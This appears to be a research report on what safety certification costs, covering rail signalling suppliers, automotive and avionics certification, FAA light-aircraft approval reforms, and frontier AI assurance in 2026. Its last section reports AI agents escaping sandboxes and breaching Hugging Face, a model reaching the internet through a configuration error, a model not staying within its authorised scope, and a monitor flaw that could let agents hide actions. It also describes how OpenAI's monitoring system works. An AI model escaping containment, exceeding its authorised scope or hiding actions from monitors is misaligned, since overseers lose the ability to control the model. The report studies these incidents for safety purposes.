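Between 2006–07 and 2020–21, 55 per cent of the signalling work that Network Rail planned never reached the market. A supplier that expects this to continue would want about £440 million of planned work before counting on £200 million. If the supplier spends £20 million four years before it earns anything, interest at 10 per cent a year also raises the amount it must recover to about £29 million, and the work it needs from £200 million to £290 million.

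The £15 million to £20 million pays for more than safety evidence. Network Rail said that two interlockings designed for other European countries "easily met the safety requirements", but their core software needed considerable redesign to follow British signalling principles.

Network Rail's buying habits also make it harder for new suppliers to enter the market. A company with a new product needs one of Network Rail's regional asset managers to sponsor a trial, but those managers have little reason to be the first to try it, since a late or unreliable project would count against them. They also prefer to have few types of equipment, because maintenance engineers need a separate, current qualification for each type. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) found tenders that required products owned by the established suppliers, and found that Network Rail paid less on average for projects it put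 out to competition than for those it awarded directly.

The industry has become more concentrated since the Commission's decision. Alstom bought Bombardier's rail business in 2021, and in October 2023 the Commission conditionally allowed Hitachi to buy Thales's signalling business, as Agence Europe's *Commission authorises, subject to conditions, acquisition of railway signalling activities* reported. In their *Submission on ETCS ATP Wayside Re-signalling Projects*, Hitachi and Thales told Britain's competition authority that neither had the incentives, capabilities or resources to challenge Siemens and Alstom there. They were arguing for the merger, so they had good reason to play down their own strength.

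### Certified components for cars

Carmakers pass the requirements of ISO 26262 down to their suppliers. A carmaker and its supplier agree in writing who will do each safety task and which documents each will hand over, and the supplier makes similar agreements with the companies that sell it chips and software. A small company with three customers may therefore have to answer three sets of questions and undergo three audits for one product.

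ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a component before it has a customer, as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about how the component will be used, such as how quickly the rest of the car will react to an error signal, and bases its safety evidence on them. Each buyer then checks that the assumptions hold in its own car. If 20 buyers split the $10 million cost of the evidence equally, each pays $500,000 plus the cost of its own check.

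Certified components make it cheaper to enter the market for finished products, but they also create a new market with high fixed costs. In avionics, a handful of companies, including Wind River, Green Hills and SYSGO, sell most certified operating systems for shared computers. If a new supplier earned a hypothetical $500,000 from each aircraft programme, it would need 7 to 18 programmes to recover the $3.5 million to $8.7 million estimated earlier for a separation kernel. It would also have to persuade customers to switch, which would require them to retest the applications they built on the old system.

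### Separating certification from other causes

Certification is only one reason these industries have few suppliers. Aircraft and railway equipment stays in service for decades, so customers prefer a supplier that will still exist to repair it. A large company can also pay accident damages that would bankrupt a small one. Work for one customer builds the record and personal contacts that help win the next contract. Many industries with high development costs have few suppliers even without safety rules.

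Some of these causes also depend on certification. Customers keep old equipment partly because reopening an approval is expensive, and a supplier's record of approved projects counts as evidence that it can get the next one approved. Certification therefore accounts for more of the concentration than is left after subtracting the other causes, but not for all of it.

Neither the Commission nor ORR tried to measure the effect of certification alone. The Commission was predicting the consequences of one merger, and ORR called the supplier-side and buyer-side barriers "overlapping and interrelated".

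A study could isolate the effect of certification cost on new suppliers by comparing countries where approval rules changed at different times. The EU Agency for Railways took over train authorisation in eight member states in June 2019 and in the rest during 2020. If repeated national approvals had been keeping suppliers out, tenders for on-board units should have attracted more new bidders in the first group than in the second. One year is probably too short for this test because developing a unit takes longer, and the pandemic also disrupted the railways in 2020.

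Another option is to compare products that have similar customers and service lives but need different levels of evidence. Passenger entertainment systems and cockpit displays both stay in aircraft for many years, but DO-178C has no objectives for level E entertainment software. If both markets were equally concentrated, certification would probably not be the main cause of that concentration. The comparison would need to allow for differences in technical difficulty and liability, and for airlines usually choosing the entertainment system.

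### Entrants and how they paid

The suppliers that did get in seldom paid for the evidence from sales of the new product alone.

| Entrant | Product | How it covered the cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAF, a Spanish train maker | ETCS on-board units | Fitted them to its own trains | Almost no sales for other makers' trains by 2019 |
| Siemens | Interlockings in Belgium | Won a re-signalling contract in 2015 and got approval afterwards | Already a major supplier elsewhere |
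| Ansaldo, now part of Hitachi | Interlockings in Britain | Won contracts in 1999 and 2016 | Needed approval for a new product the second time |
| Ferrous Systems, a German software company | Compiler for the Rust language | Started from free software, worked with partners and sells support | Certificates for its library stop at lower levels than those for the compiler |

Siemens's entry into the Belgian market depended on Infrabel's willingness to wait for approval. Infrabel let bidders seek approval after the contract award to attract more of them. Ansaldo, Thales and Bombardier had shown interest, but only Siemens and Alstom submitted offers that met Infrabel's terms, so postponing approval evidently did not remove the other obstacles.

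Ferrous Systems reduced the cost by building on the existing compiler for Rust, a programming language. The compiler rejects many memory errors, and volunteers and companies develop it as free software. Ferrous Systems' version, Ferrocene, is the standard compiler with the evidence needed to qualify it. Florian's *Ferrocene update* describes joint development with AdaCore and experience the two companies gained on a qualification project for a carmaker. Florian and Pietro's *Officially Qualified* announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had qualified the first release under ISO 26262 and IEC 61508.

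Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene* states that the source code and full qualification documents are available under open licences, and that the company provides ready-built versions to customers and partners and offers long-term support. A competitor could start from the same documents, but it would need its own certificate and people who understood the evidence well enough to defend it.

Ferrous Systems states that release 26.05 of its Ferrocene compiler, from 2026, is qualified for ASIL D, SIL 3 and the strictest class of medical software. The company also helps customers seeking approval at SIL 4 or under DO-178C. Programs also call functions from Rust's core library, so a qualified compiler is not enough. Ferrous Systems reports that it began work on certifying part of that library in 2023 and obtained a SIL 2 certificate in late 2025, with tools and staff time from two other companies. Williams,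 in *Ferrocene 26.02.0 adds automotive core certification*, reported that a certificate for ASIL B followed in 2026. A team building ASIL D software can therefore use the qualified compiler but needs further evidence for any library functions it calls.

Linux is harder to certify because its kernel has tens of millions of lines of code from thousands of contributors who did not follow a safety standard, and a new version appears every two or three months. Since 2019 the Linux Foundation's ELISA project has been developing methods and documents for using Linux in safety-critical systems, but it does not certify the kernel. A company that wants a certificate must itself choose a version, limit which functions it uses and pay for the safety evidence. It must also re-examine part of that evidence whenever it adopts a security fix.

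## Whether certification cost keeps safer technology out of service

High approval costs can keep safety devices out of service. If approval raises the price of a $2,000 warning device to $10,000, some pilots will fly without it, and a few will die in accidents it would have prevented. Investigators will attribute those accidents to bad weather or pilot error, not to the approval rule. When an approved device causes a death, however, they can name the product and the official who approved it. Regulators therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad device than delaying a good one.

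The opposing argument is that safety devices can also cause accidents. A display that shows level wings during a turn can lead a pilot in cloud to fly into the ground, and a pilot with a weather map may make a flight he would otherwise have cancelled. Cheaper approval puts more devices into aircraft with less evidence about how they fail.

Small aircraft in the United States offer the best test, because the FAA has loosened their rules in steps and they crash often enough to provide useful statistics. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated an average of 1,500 accidents a year in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, with more than 400 deaths. The FAA (2019) wrote in its safety magazine that nobody was building new aircraft for flight schools and private owners in the early 1990s because of high certification costs and the threat of liability claims.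 A 1994 law on liability helped to restart production, so certification was not the only obstacle.

### Six steps towards cheaper approval

| Year | Change | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | AC 23.1309-1C | Set lower software levels for small aircraft |
| 2014 | Angle-of-attack policy | Simplified approval of indicators that warn of a stall |
| 2016 | NORSEE policy | Extended the simpler route to other safety equipment that no rule requires |
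| 2016 | Approvals for low-cost displays | Let owners of some certified aircraft fit displays designed for home-built ones |
| 2017 | Part 23 rewrite | Replaced detailed design rules with safety goals and industry standards |
| 2025 | MOSAIC | Let larger aircraft qualify as light-sport aircraft, which need no type certificate |

The 1999 guidance sorted small aircraft into four classes. In the lowest class, mostly aircraft with one piston engine, a catastrophic failure may occur at most once in a million flight hours, and software that could cause one needs only level C. For an airliner, the limit is once in a billion hours and the software needs level A. At Rockwell Collins's rates, 100,000 lines of code would take 20,000 to 53,000 hours of work at level C and 67,000 to 267,000 at level A, so level C takes 70 to 80 per cent less work.

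A display that just met the limit would add little to the risk of flying light aircraft. One group of these aircraft had about ten fatal accidents per million hours in 2006 and 2007, and the display would raise that rate by at most a tenth, though several systems at the limit would raise it more.

The FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) sets out a policy for equipment that no regulation requires. Its simplest route is for minor changes whose failure would have only minor effects. Two companies using the policy reported savings. Rosen, which makes sun visors, told the FAA's magazine that its first approval took a month and a half, compared with 18 months to two years under the older process, but it did not yet know whether the policy would lower its prices. The founder of AeroVonics, an avionics company, said getting a product to market cost about 90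 per cent less than by the traditional route, but did not claim a similar saving in time.

By the end of February 2019 the FAA had issued only about a dozen NORSEE approvals, for products that included USB chargers, tablet mounts and a multi-function display. Autopilots that move the main flight controls did not qualify, because the FAA considered them a major change to an aircraft's approved design. This cheaper route therefore helps least with devices that can intervene when the pilot fails to act. According to AVweb's *FAA Eases Safety Gear Approvals*, the approval covers only the equipment, so a major alteration to an aircraft may still need separate certification.

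The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) supported the policy partly because loss of control accounts for 40 per cent of fatal accidents in general aviation. Angle-of-attack indicators address that problem directly. Unlike MCAS on the 737 MAX, they only inform the pilot, who can still fly by airspeed if the indicator fails. No one has published a measurement of how either the 2014 policy or NORSEE affected accidents.

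The low-cost displays reached certified aircraft through separate approvals in 2016. One allowed owners of some Cessnas and Pipers to install the Dynon D10A, a display designed for home-built aircraft. Garmin's G5 followed that year at roughly $2,000. A Garmin executive later said that the Part 23 rewrite had allowed the company to bring low-cost products such as the G5 to market, but the rewrite took effect in August 2017, after the G5 went on sale for certified aircraft. Earlier, narrower changes were therefore at least partly responsible.

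It is too early to measure MOSAIC's effect on accidents. The FAA issued the rule in July 2025, and its provisions on certifying new light-sport aircraft took effect only in July 2026.

### Capstone in Alaska

In remote parts of Alaska, pilots of small aircraft fly through mountains and bad weather with little help from radar. The FAA's Capstone programme gave them satellite navigation and a cockpit screen showing terrain maps, traffic and weather. It began in the south-west of the state in 2000 and in the south-east in 2003. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA paid to equip about 180 aircraft, including every air taxi in the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta. Capstone therefore tested the equipment's effects when price was not an obstacle.

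Mitre, a non-profit organisation that advises the FAA, compared aircraft with and without Capstone equipment in 2000 and 2001 and found 40 per cent fewer accidents among the equipped ones. The equipment probably doesn't explain all of that difference. Mitre also estimated that Capstone could have prevented 25 per cent of crashes into terrain and navigation accidents and 11 per cent of mid-air collisions, which would add up to only 36 per cent even if both were shares of all accidents. Chance or better-run operators may explain some of the difference.

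AVweb's *Safest Year In Two Decades For Alaska* reported 100 accidents in the state in one year, down from 173 in 1995, and said the number had fallen for five years. It credited both Capstone and the Medallion Program, which lowered insurance premiums for air carriers that completed safety programmes. Capstone equipment could not prevent every accident. The FAA's *Capstone Phase II Implementation and Impact Assessment Summary Report* (2005) counted two accidents that year in partly equipped aircraft, one mechanical and one on soft sand, and judged that Capstone would have prevented neither.

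*Better With ADS-B The Proof is In* is a later study of aircraft with ADS-B In, equipment that receives the same kinds of broadcasts. It reports about 90 accidents avoided in Alaska between 2005 and 2017, but no statistically significant reduction in fatal ones. In the rest of the continental United States, equipped aircraft had about 50 per cent fewer accidents of four relevant types between 2013 and 2017, and about 90 per cent fewer fatal ones. The 90 per cent figure is based on few accidents. If the equipment avoided 16 fatal accidents, about 18 were expected and about two occurred.

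Owners chose whether to buy ADS-B In, and those who did may have been more careful pilots. AOPA's *Study shows accidents less likely with ADS-B In* quotes a caveat from the analysis that it does not prove the equipment could have prevented the other accidents. The FAA had assumed a 20 per cent reduction when it justified building the ground stations, so even half the observed effect would have roughly matched its forecast.

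### Glass cockpits in light aircraft

The lower software levels came before the glass cockpit, in which computer screens replace mechanical dials. Hennig (2012), presenting for the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, said that a new FAA certification policy in the 1990s preceded the first glass cockpits in light aircraft. Glass cockpits then spread very quickly. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) cites the association's count that 92 per cent of the 2,540 piston aircraft delivered in 2006 had them.

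The NTSB expected the screens to improve safety, and tested this in *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010). The study compared single-engine piston aircraft of the same makes and models, built between 2002 and 2006 with either screens or dials. It counted their accidents from 2002 to 2008 and estimated their flying hours for 2006 and 2007 from an FAA survey of owners. AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) and Plane & Pilot give the main results. The fatal accidents in each group and the last row of this table are calculated from those results.

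| | Screens | Dials |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 39 | 23 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft, 2002–2008 | 7.1 | 8.1 |

The aircraft with screens had 2.4 times the fatal accident rate of those with dials per hour flown. They had slightly fewer fatal accidents per aircraft, but that comparison is biased in their favour because they flew fewer hours a year. The hourly rates are uncertain because they are based on small numbers of accidents, and only 33 per cent of the surveyed owners with screens and 24.7 per cent of those with dials replied.

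The two groups of aircraft were also used differently. Flight schools used more of the aircraft with dials, whose accidents tended to happen at low speed during take-off or landing. Owners used the aircraft with screens for longer trips, more often in cloud, where accidents are more likely to be fatal. Plane & Pilot argued that a fairer comparison was with personal and business flights across general aviation, which had 1.89 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, compared with 1.65 for aircraft with screens. But that fleet included much older aircraft, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the screens either.

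Differences in use do not fully explain the poor results for aircraft with screens. These aircraft did worse at night and in cloud, where the screens should have helped most, although their pilots had more flying hours and were more likely to hold an instrument rating, the qualification for flying in cloud. Collisions with terrain made up 16 per cent of accidents in aircraft with screens, compared with 8 per cent in aircraft with dials. Some pilots may have accepted harder flights because the screens made those flights look manageable.

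An earlier AOPA study, reported by General Aviation News (2007), also had mixed results. Aircraft with advanced displays had fewer accidents from fuel shortage and low-level manoeuvring, but weather was involved in nearly 45 per cent of their fatal accidents, compared with 16 per cent across general aviation. A larger AOPA study of more than 20,000 aircraft built between 1996 and 2010 found little overall difference between aircraft with screens and those with dials, though aircraft with screens had more take-off and landing accidents. It based accident rates on years in service because AOPA had no flying hours for individual models.

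Screens also fail in new ways. In April 2007, a pilot flying over New Mexico lost the airspeed, altitude and rate of climb from his display because of a blocked pitot tube, the probe that measures air pressure for the airspeed reading. With dials he would have lost only the airspeed. The screen showed that the air data computer had failed, but not why. More testing of the code against its requirements would probably not have helped, because the problem was in the design and the pilot's knowledge of it. The NTSB recommended better manuals and training, and found that many display faults never reached the FAA's reporting system.

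All the displays in the NTSB's study were certified and fitted at the factory, so the study does not compare cheap approval with expensive approval. It still weakens the argument that safety benefits are lost when certification cost keeps new technology out of service, because it shows that a device with obvious advantages may save no lives in practice.

### Automatic recovery and learned vision

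The benefit of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is much easier to count, because each recovery is recorded. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved since late 2014. If that covers about ten years, each year of earlier service would have saved roughly one more pilot. Engineers tested forerunners on an F-16 in the 1980s and 1990s, long before the system entered service. The need for evidence contributed to the delay, but so did funding and pilots' fear of needless interventions, and military authorities approved the system outside the civil certification process.

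A civil system that recognises runways or other aircraft with a neural network is harder to approve. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from example images, and engineers cannot trace each number to a requirement. Structural coverage is also weak evidence, because the code that multiplies and adds those numbers has few decisions, and a handful of images may exercise nearly all of it. Approval has to rest instead on whether the images cover the weather, lighting and runways the aircraft will meet, and on how well the network performs on images not used in training.

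That evidence is expensive to gather for functions whose failure would be dangerous. Under the earlier rule for failure-free testing, it would take about 300,000 independent landings to show that a network gives the aircraft misleading information in no more than one landing in 100,000. Thousands of images from one approach count as roughly one trial. A system that only advises a pilot who can see the runway needs far less evidence, and a simple certified monitor can limit what a more autonomous system may do.

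Regulators are still settling the rules for machine-learned components. The FAA's 2024 roadmap favoured starting with lower-risk uses. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation and took comments until February 2026. So at the start of 2026, developers in Europe still had to agree with the authority, project by project, on what evidence would be enough. That uncertainty could delay a useful system, though nobody can yet estimate how many accidents that system would have prevented.

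### What a full accounting needs

The number of fatal accidents that a device prevents each year, after subtracting those it causes, is

N × (b − h)

N is the number of aircraft that carry the device, b is the number of fatal accidents it prevents per aircraft each year, and h is the number it causes. Stricter approval should lower h, but it raises the device's price and so lowers N.

In a hypothetical example, strict approval produces a faultless device that 10,000 aircraft owners buy, and cheaper approval produces a less reliable one that 50,000 buy. If the device prevents one fatal accident a year for every 10,000 aircraft, the strict version prevents one a year and the cheaper version prevents five. The cheaper version is then safer overall if it causes fewer than four fatal accidents a year. If the device prevents no accidents, which the NTSB's results do not rule out, the strict version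 only wastes money, while the cheaper version also causes deaths.

Each part of the sum is hard to measure. The FAA's count of NORSEE approvals does not show how many units owners bought or how many more they would have bought at a lower price. Faults are underreported, so h is unknown. The benefit would be hard to detect even with complete records. An indicator that prevented a tenth of loss-of-control accidents would cut fatal accidents by about 4 per cent. Detecting a reduction that small would take roughly 9,000 fatal accidents in each of two equal groups, or more than 40 years of accidents at the national rate.

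Comparing accident rates before and after a rule change does not isolate the rule's effect, because the rates also change for other reasons. AVweb (2024) reported that the fatal accident rate in flight training fell by nearly half between 2000 and 2019, which a study by AOPA's safety institute and Liberty University credited to sustained efforts across the industry. A before-and-after comparison could wrongly attribute part of that fall to any device introduced in those years.

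There is enough evidence to say that approval costs kept some simple devices out of light aircraft, since new products appeared when approval became cheaper. The evidence does not show how many people died as a result, or whether the cheaper devices have killed anyone. It also gives little support for relaxing the rules on systems that control the aircraft, because the simplest approvals went to equipment whose failure leaves the pilot with other instruments.

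The FAA could improve the evidence at little cost because it already surveys owners every year about flying hours and use. If it also asked when they installed each device, researchers could compare the same aircraft before and after installation and check whether owners began to fly more often at night or in cloud.

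## What assurance of frontier AI costs today

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Like the runway-recognising network, they are learned systems, but they can attempt almost any task and operate computers themselves. Neither the United States nor Europe requires an authority to approve one before release, and no authority or assessor has certified one to even the lowest functional-safety integrity level. Developers therefore decide largely for themselves how much assurance to pay for, and they publish much more about what they do than about what it costs.

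### The evidence developers produce

Developers test a model before they release it. Capability evaluations measure whether it could do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Alignment evaluations check whether it behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it cheats on a task when it has the chance. The developer usually publishes results in a system card released with the model. Outside organisations, such as the non-profit METR, also test some models.

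Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this work under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe given their abilities and safeguards. The first Risk Report under version 3 is more than 100 pages long, with parts redacted. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of these reports since April 2026.

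The original version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026, so any pause since then has been at the company's discretion.

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own employees and public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each move to the next stage. Models in training have no live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the sandboxes (isolated computers) where training takes place. OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before wider use inside the company.

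### Safety cases for training runs

AI developers have recently begun to borrow the safety case from industries such as rail and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that they use safety cases to argue that their systems do not pose unacceptable risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan still described the debate about these safety cases as "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

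OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea earlier, to reinforcement learning (RL). In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what the guidelines ask for:

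- Developers clean the training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in a task.
- They track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further training.
- Automated graders cannot see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions from monitors.
- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can alter.

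Several senior managers review the case, and each can veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the managers responsible for training should also answer for the case in their performance reviews. This would give them a personal reason to take it seriously, but every reviewer still works for the company.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By 18 November it had added safety cases to its process, and it acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. It has not published how many hours a case takes to write and review.

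### What an evaluation costs to run

Published benchmarks give a rough idea of computing costs. *Risky-Bench* (2026) tested the safety of seven AI agents on about 1,000 runs each and reported a total cost of about $1,500. Its own price and usage figures imply about $2,400, and the difference is mainly due to low estimates for two of the more expensive models. At either total, the average run cost well under a dollar.

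Harder tasks cost much more. *AutoformBench* (2026) measured how well nine models could translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language that a computer can check. It recorded $125,606 of spending on 3,069 runs, or about $41 each.

| Runs in *AutoformBench* | Number | Spending | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 1,700 | $47,930 | $28 |
| Unsuccessful | 1,369 | $77,677 | $57 |

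A failed run cost twice as much as a successful one, since a model that cannot solve a problem tends to keep trying. The 59 tasks that no model solved accounted for almost a quarter of the spending. This raises the cost of safety testing, because a developer who wants to show that a model cannot do something dangerous is paying for failed runs. One failure is also weak evidence, so the developer has to allow many long attempts.

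Even so, $126,000 is tiny compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. Most of the expense of evaluation probably comes from paying the experts who write realistic tasks, study the results and try to provoke bad behaviour. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the total cost of its evaluations.

### Monitoring and its share of compute

The best published cost figure is for monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. It then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and to all reinforcement learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

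OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (unit of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages the staff on duty, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

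OpenAI estimates that its AI safety monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, inference being the computation a model does when it runs. OpenAI did not say what share of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the estimate does not give the increase in its total compute. If a company monitors a share m of its compute, monitoring adds 0.2 × m to the total, so monitoring 30 per cent would require 6 per cent more compute.

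Some evidence suggests that the spending improves protection. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay is an easy test because OpenAI already knew what had happened. In September the system caught a new breach within 15 minutes. But in a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not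 verified the repairs.

Investigating an incident also costs money. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside experts who estimated that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the breach. The estimate excludes staff costs.

### People and security

Anthropic has published staff numbers instead of costs. It first moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security and monitoring. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. At an assumed $1 million each per year, 100 people would cost $100 million a year. The company would have paid them anyway, so the larger loss may be the work they would otherwise have done on new models.

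Anthropic also reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These measures should make it harder to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. They also protect trade secrets, so a commercially minded company would have paid for part of this work even without concern for public safety.

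### The pauses of 2026

Delay is the most visible burden of assurance, and developers have described it more precisely than their spending. The table gives only when the hold on OpenAI's largest RL run ended, because it is unclear when it began.

| Company | What stopped | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | To strengthen safeguards after the Hugging Face incident |
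| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | On hold until 28 August | To test safeguards on smaller runs first |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal inference of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date by 18 November | More time needed to meet safety standards |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To meet a higher standard of security and alignment |

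In July OpenAI suspended employees' access to a model trained for long tasks after it took unwanted actions that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes building new evaluations from those failures before restoring limited access.

During the August pause, other research and work on customer products continued. The September pause was shorter but broader, and began after a model exploited a configuration error to get online. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's agents then tested the defences and found ways to escape sandboxes and reach the internet, and that the company closed these routes before it resumed training.

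Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the lost revenue, which would depend on how many customers would have paid more for the new model than for the existing Astra, or would have switched to it from a competitor.

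Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports another, recurring delay, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

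A company need not leave its computers idle during a pause. If a pause idled $10 billion of hardware that loses its value evenly over four years, it would waste $6.8 million a day, or $75 million over 11 days. If the company instead used the hardware for safety tests or to serve customers, the waste would be smaller, and the main drawback would be a delay to the next model.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a related choice, whether extra computing power for safety research should come from customers or from research that makes models more capable. Taking it from capability research delays better models. The delay also gives safety progress more time, which helps when much of that progress happens without dedicated compute. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that the length of a pause is a poor measure of its net burden.

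OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also complains of a competitive disadvantage, because it took precautions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. OpenAI was arguing for shared standards at the time, and Amodei for legislation, so both had a reason to emphasise the burden of acting alone.

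Developers rarely publish the date they finished a model, so the usual gap before release is difficult to measure. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023, after seven months of testing and improvement. For Astra, the nearest equivalent is the 27 days between 7 August 2026, when OpenAI decided the model might have critical cyber capabilities, and 3 September, when it began the release. The two intervals measure different things, and OpenAI spent some of the seven months making GPT-4 more useful.

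### Legal duties and what they are expected to cost

Laws now require some of this evidence. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above a certain amount of training compute, must also evaluate and secure their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance.

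California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual outside audits.

The best-known official cost estimate covers high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, such as software that ranks job applicants, rather than frontier AI. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that, for a system costing about €170,000, meeting the Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's cost in total. A study for the Commission also estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about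 €71,000 a year to maintain it, so a small company with one product could spend more on the management system than on the product.

None of these figures applies to a frontier model. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them later without a new impact assessment. Taking 5 to 9 per cent of a billion-dollar development budget would give $50 million to $90 million, but that assumes compliance costs grow in proportion to the model's cost. Writing a safety framework probably takes a similar effort for a model that cost ten times as much to train. Neither California nor New York has an estimate that can be used instead.

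Publishing documents probably adds little cost for the leading developers, because they already produce most of them. GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its existing practices match California's law and the EU Code. A developer without such practices would pay more.

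Audits are more likely to add work. A hypothetical audit by 20 people for six months at $300 an hour would cost about $5.5 million, plus the time of the employees who answer the auditors' questions. The amount of work will depend heavily on the law's wording, because checking whether a company followed its own framework takes much less effort than checking whether the framework makes its models safe.

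Some companies also use general management standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform it. ISO 42001 certification shows that an organisation has a system for managing AI risks, but not how rarely a particular model fails, and it cannot replace a SIL or a DAL.

### Assurance within the cost of a frontier model

The most detailed public breakdown of development cost comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues broke down the estimated cost of developing four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

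| Item | Share of development cost |
|---|---|
| Research and development staff, including shares | 29–49% |
| AI chips | 23–32% |
| Other server parts | 15–22% |
| Connections between servers | 9–13% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

Hardware and energy took 51 to 71 per cent of the development cost. If 30 per cent of that compute were monitored at OpenAI's rate, monitoring would add 3 to 4 per cent to the development cost. The newest model in this breakdown dates from 2023, and spending and training methods have changed greatly since then.

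Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models rather than final training runs for released models. Monitoring only final training runs would therefore cost little but miss most of the activity, including internal research models like the one behind the July incident.

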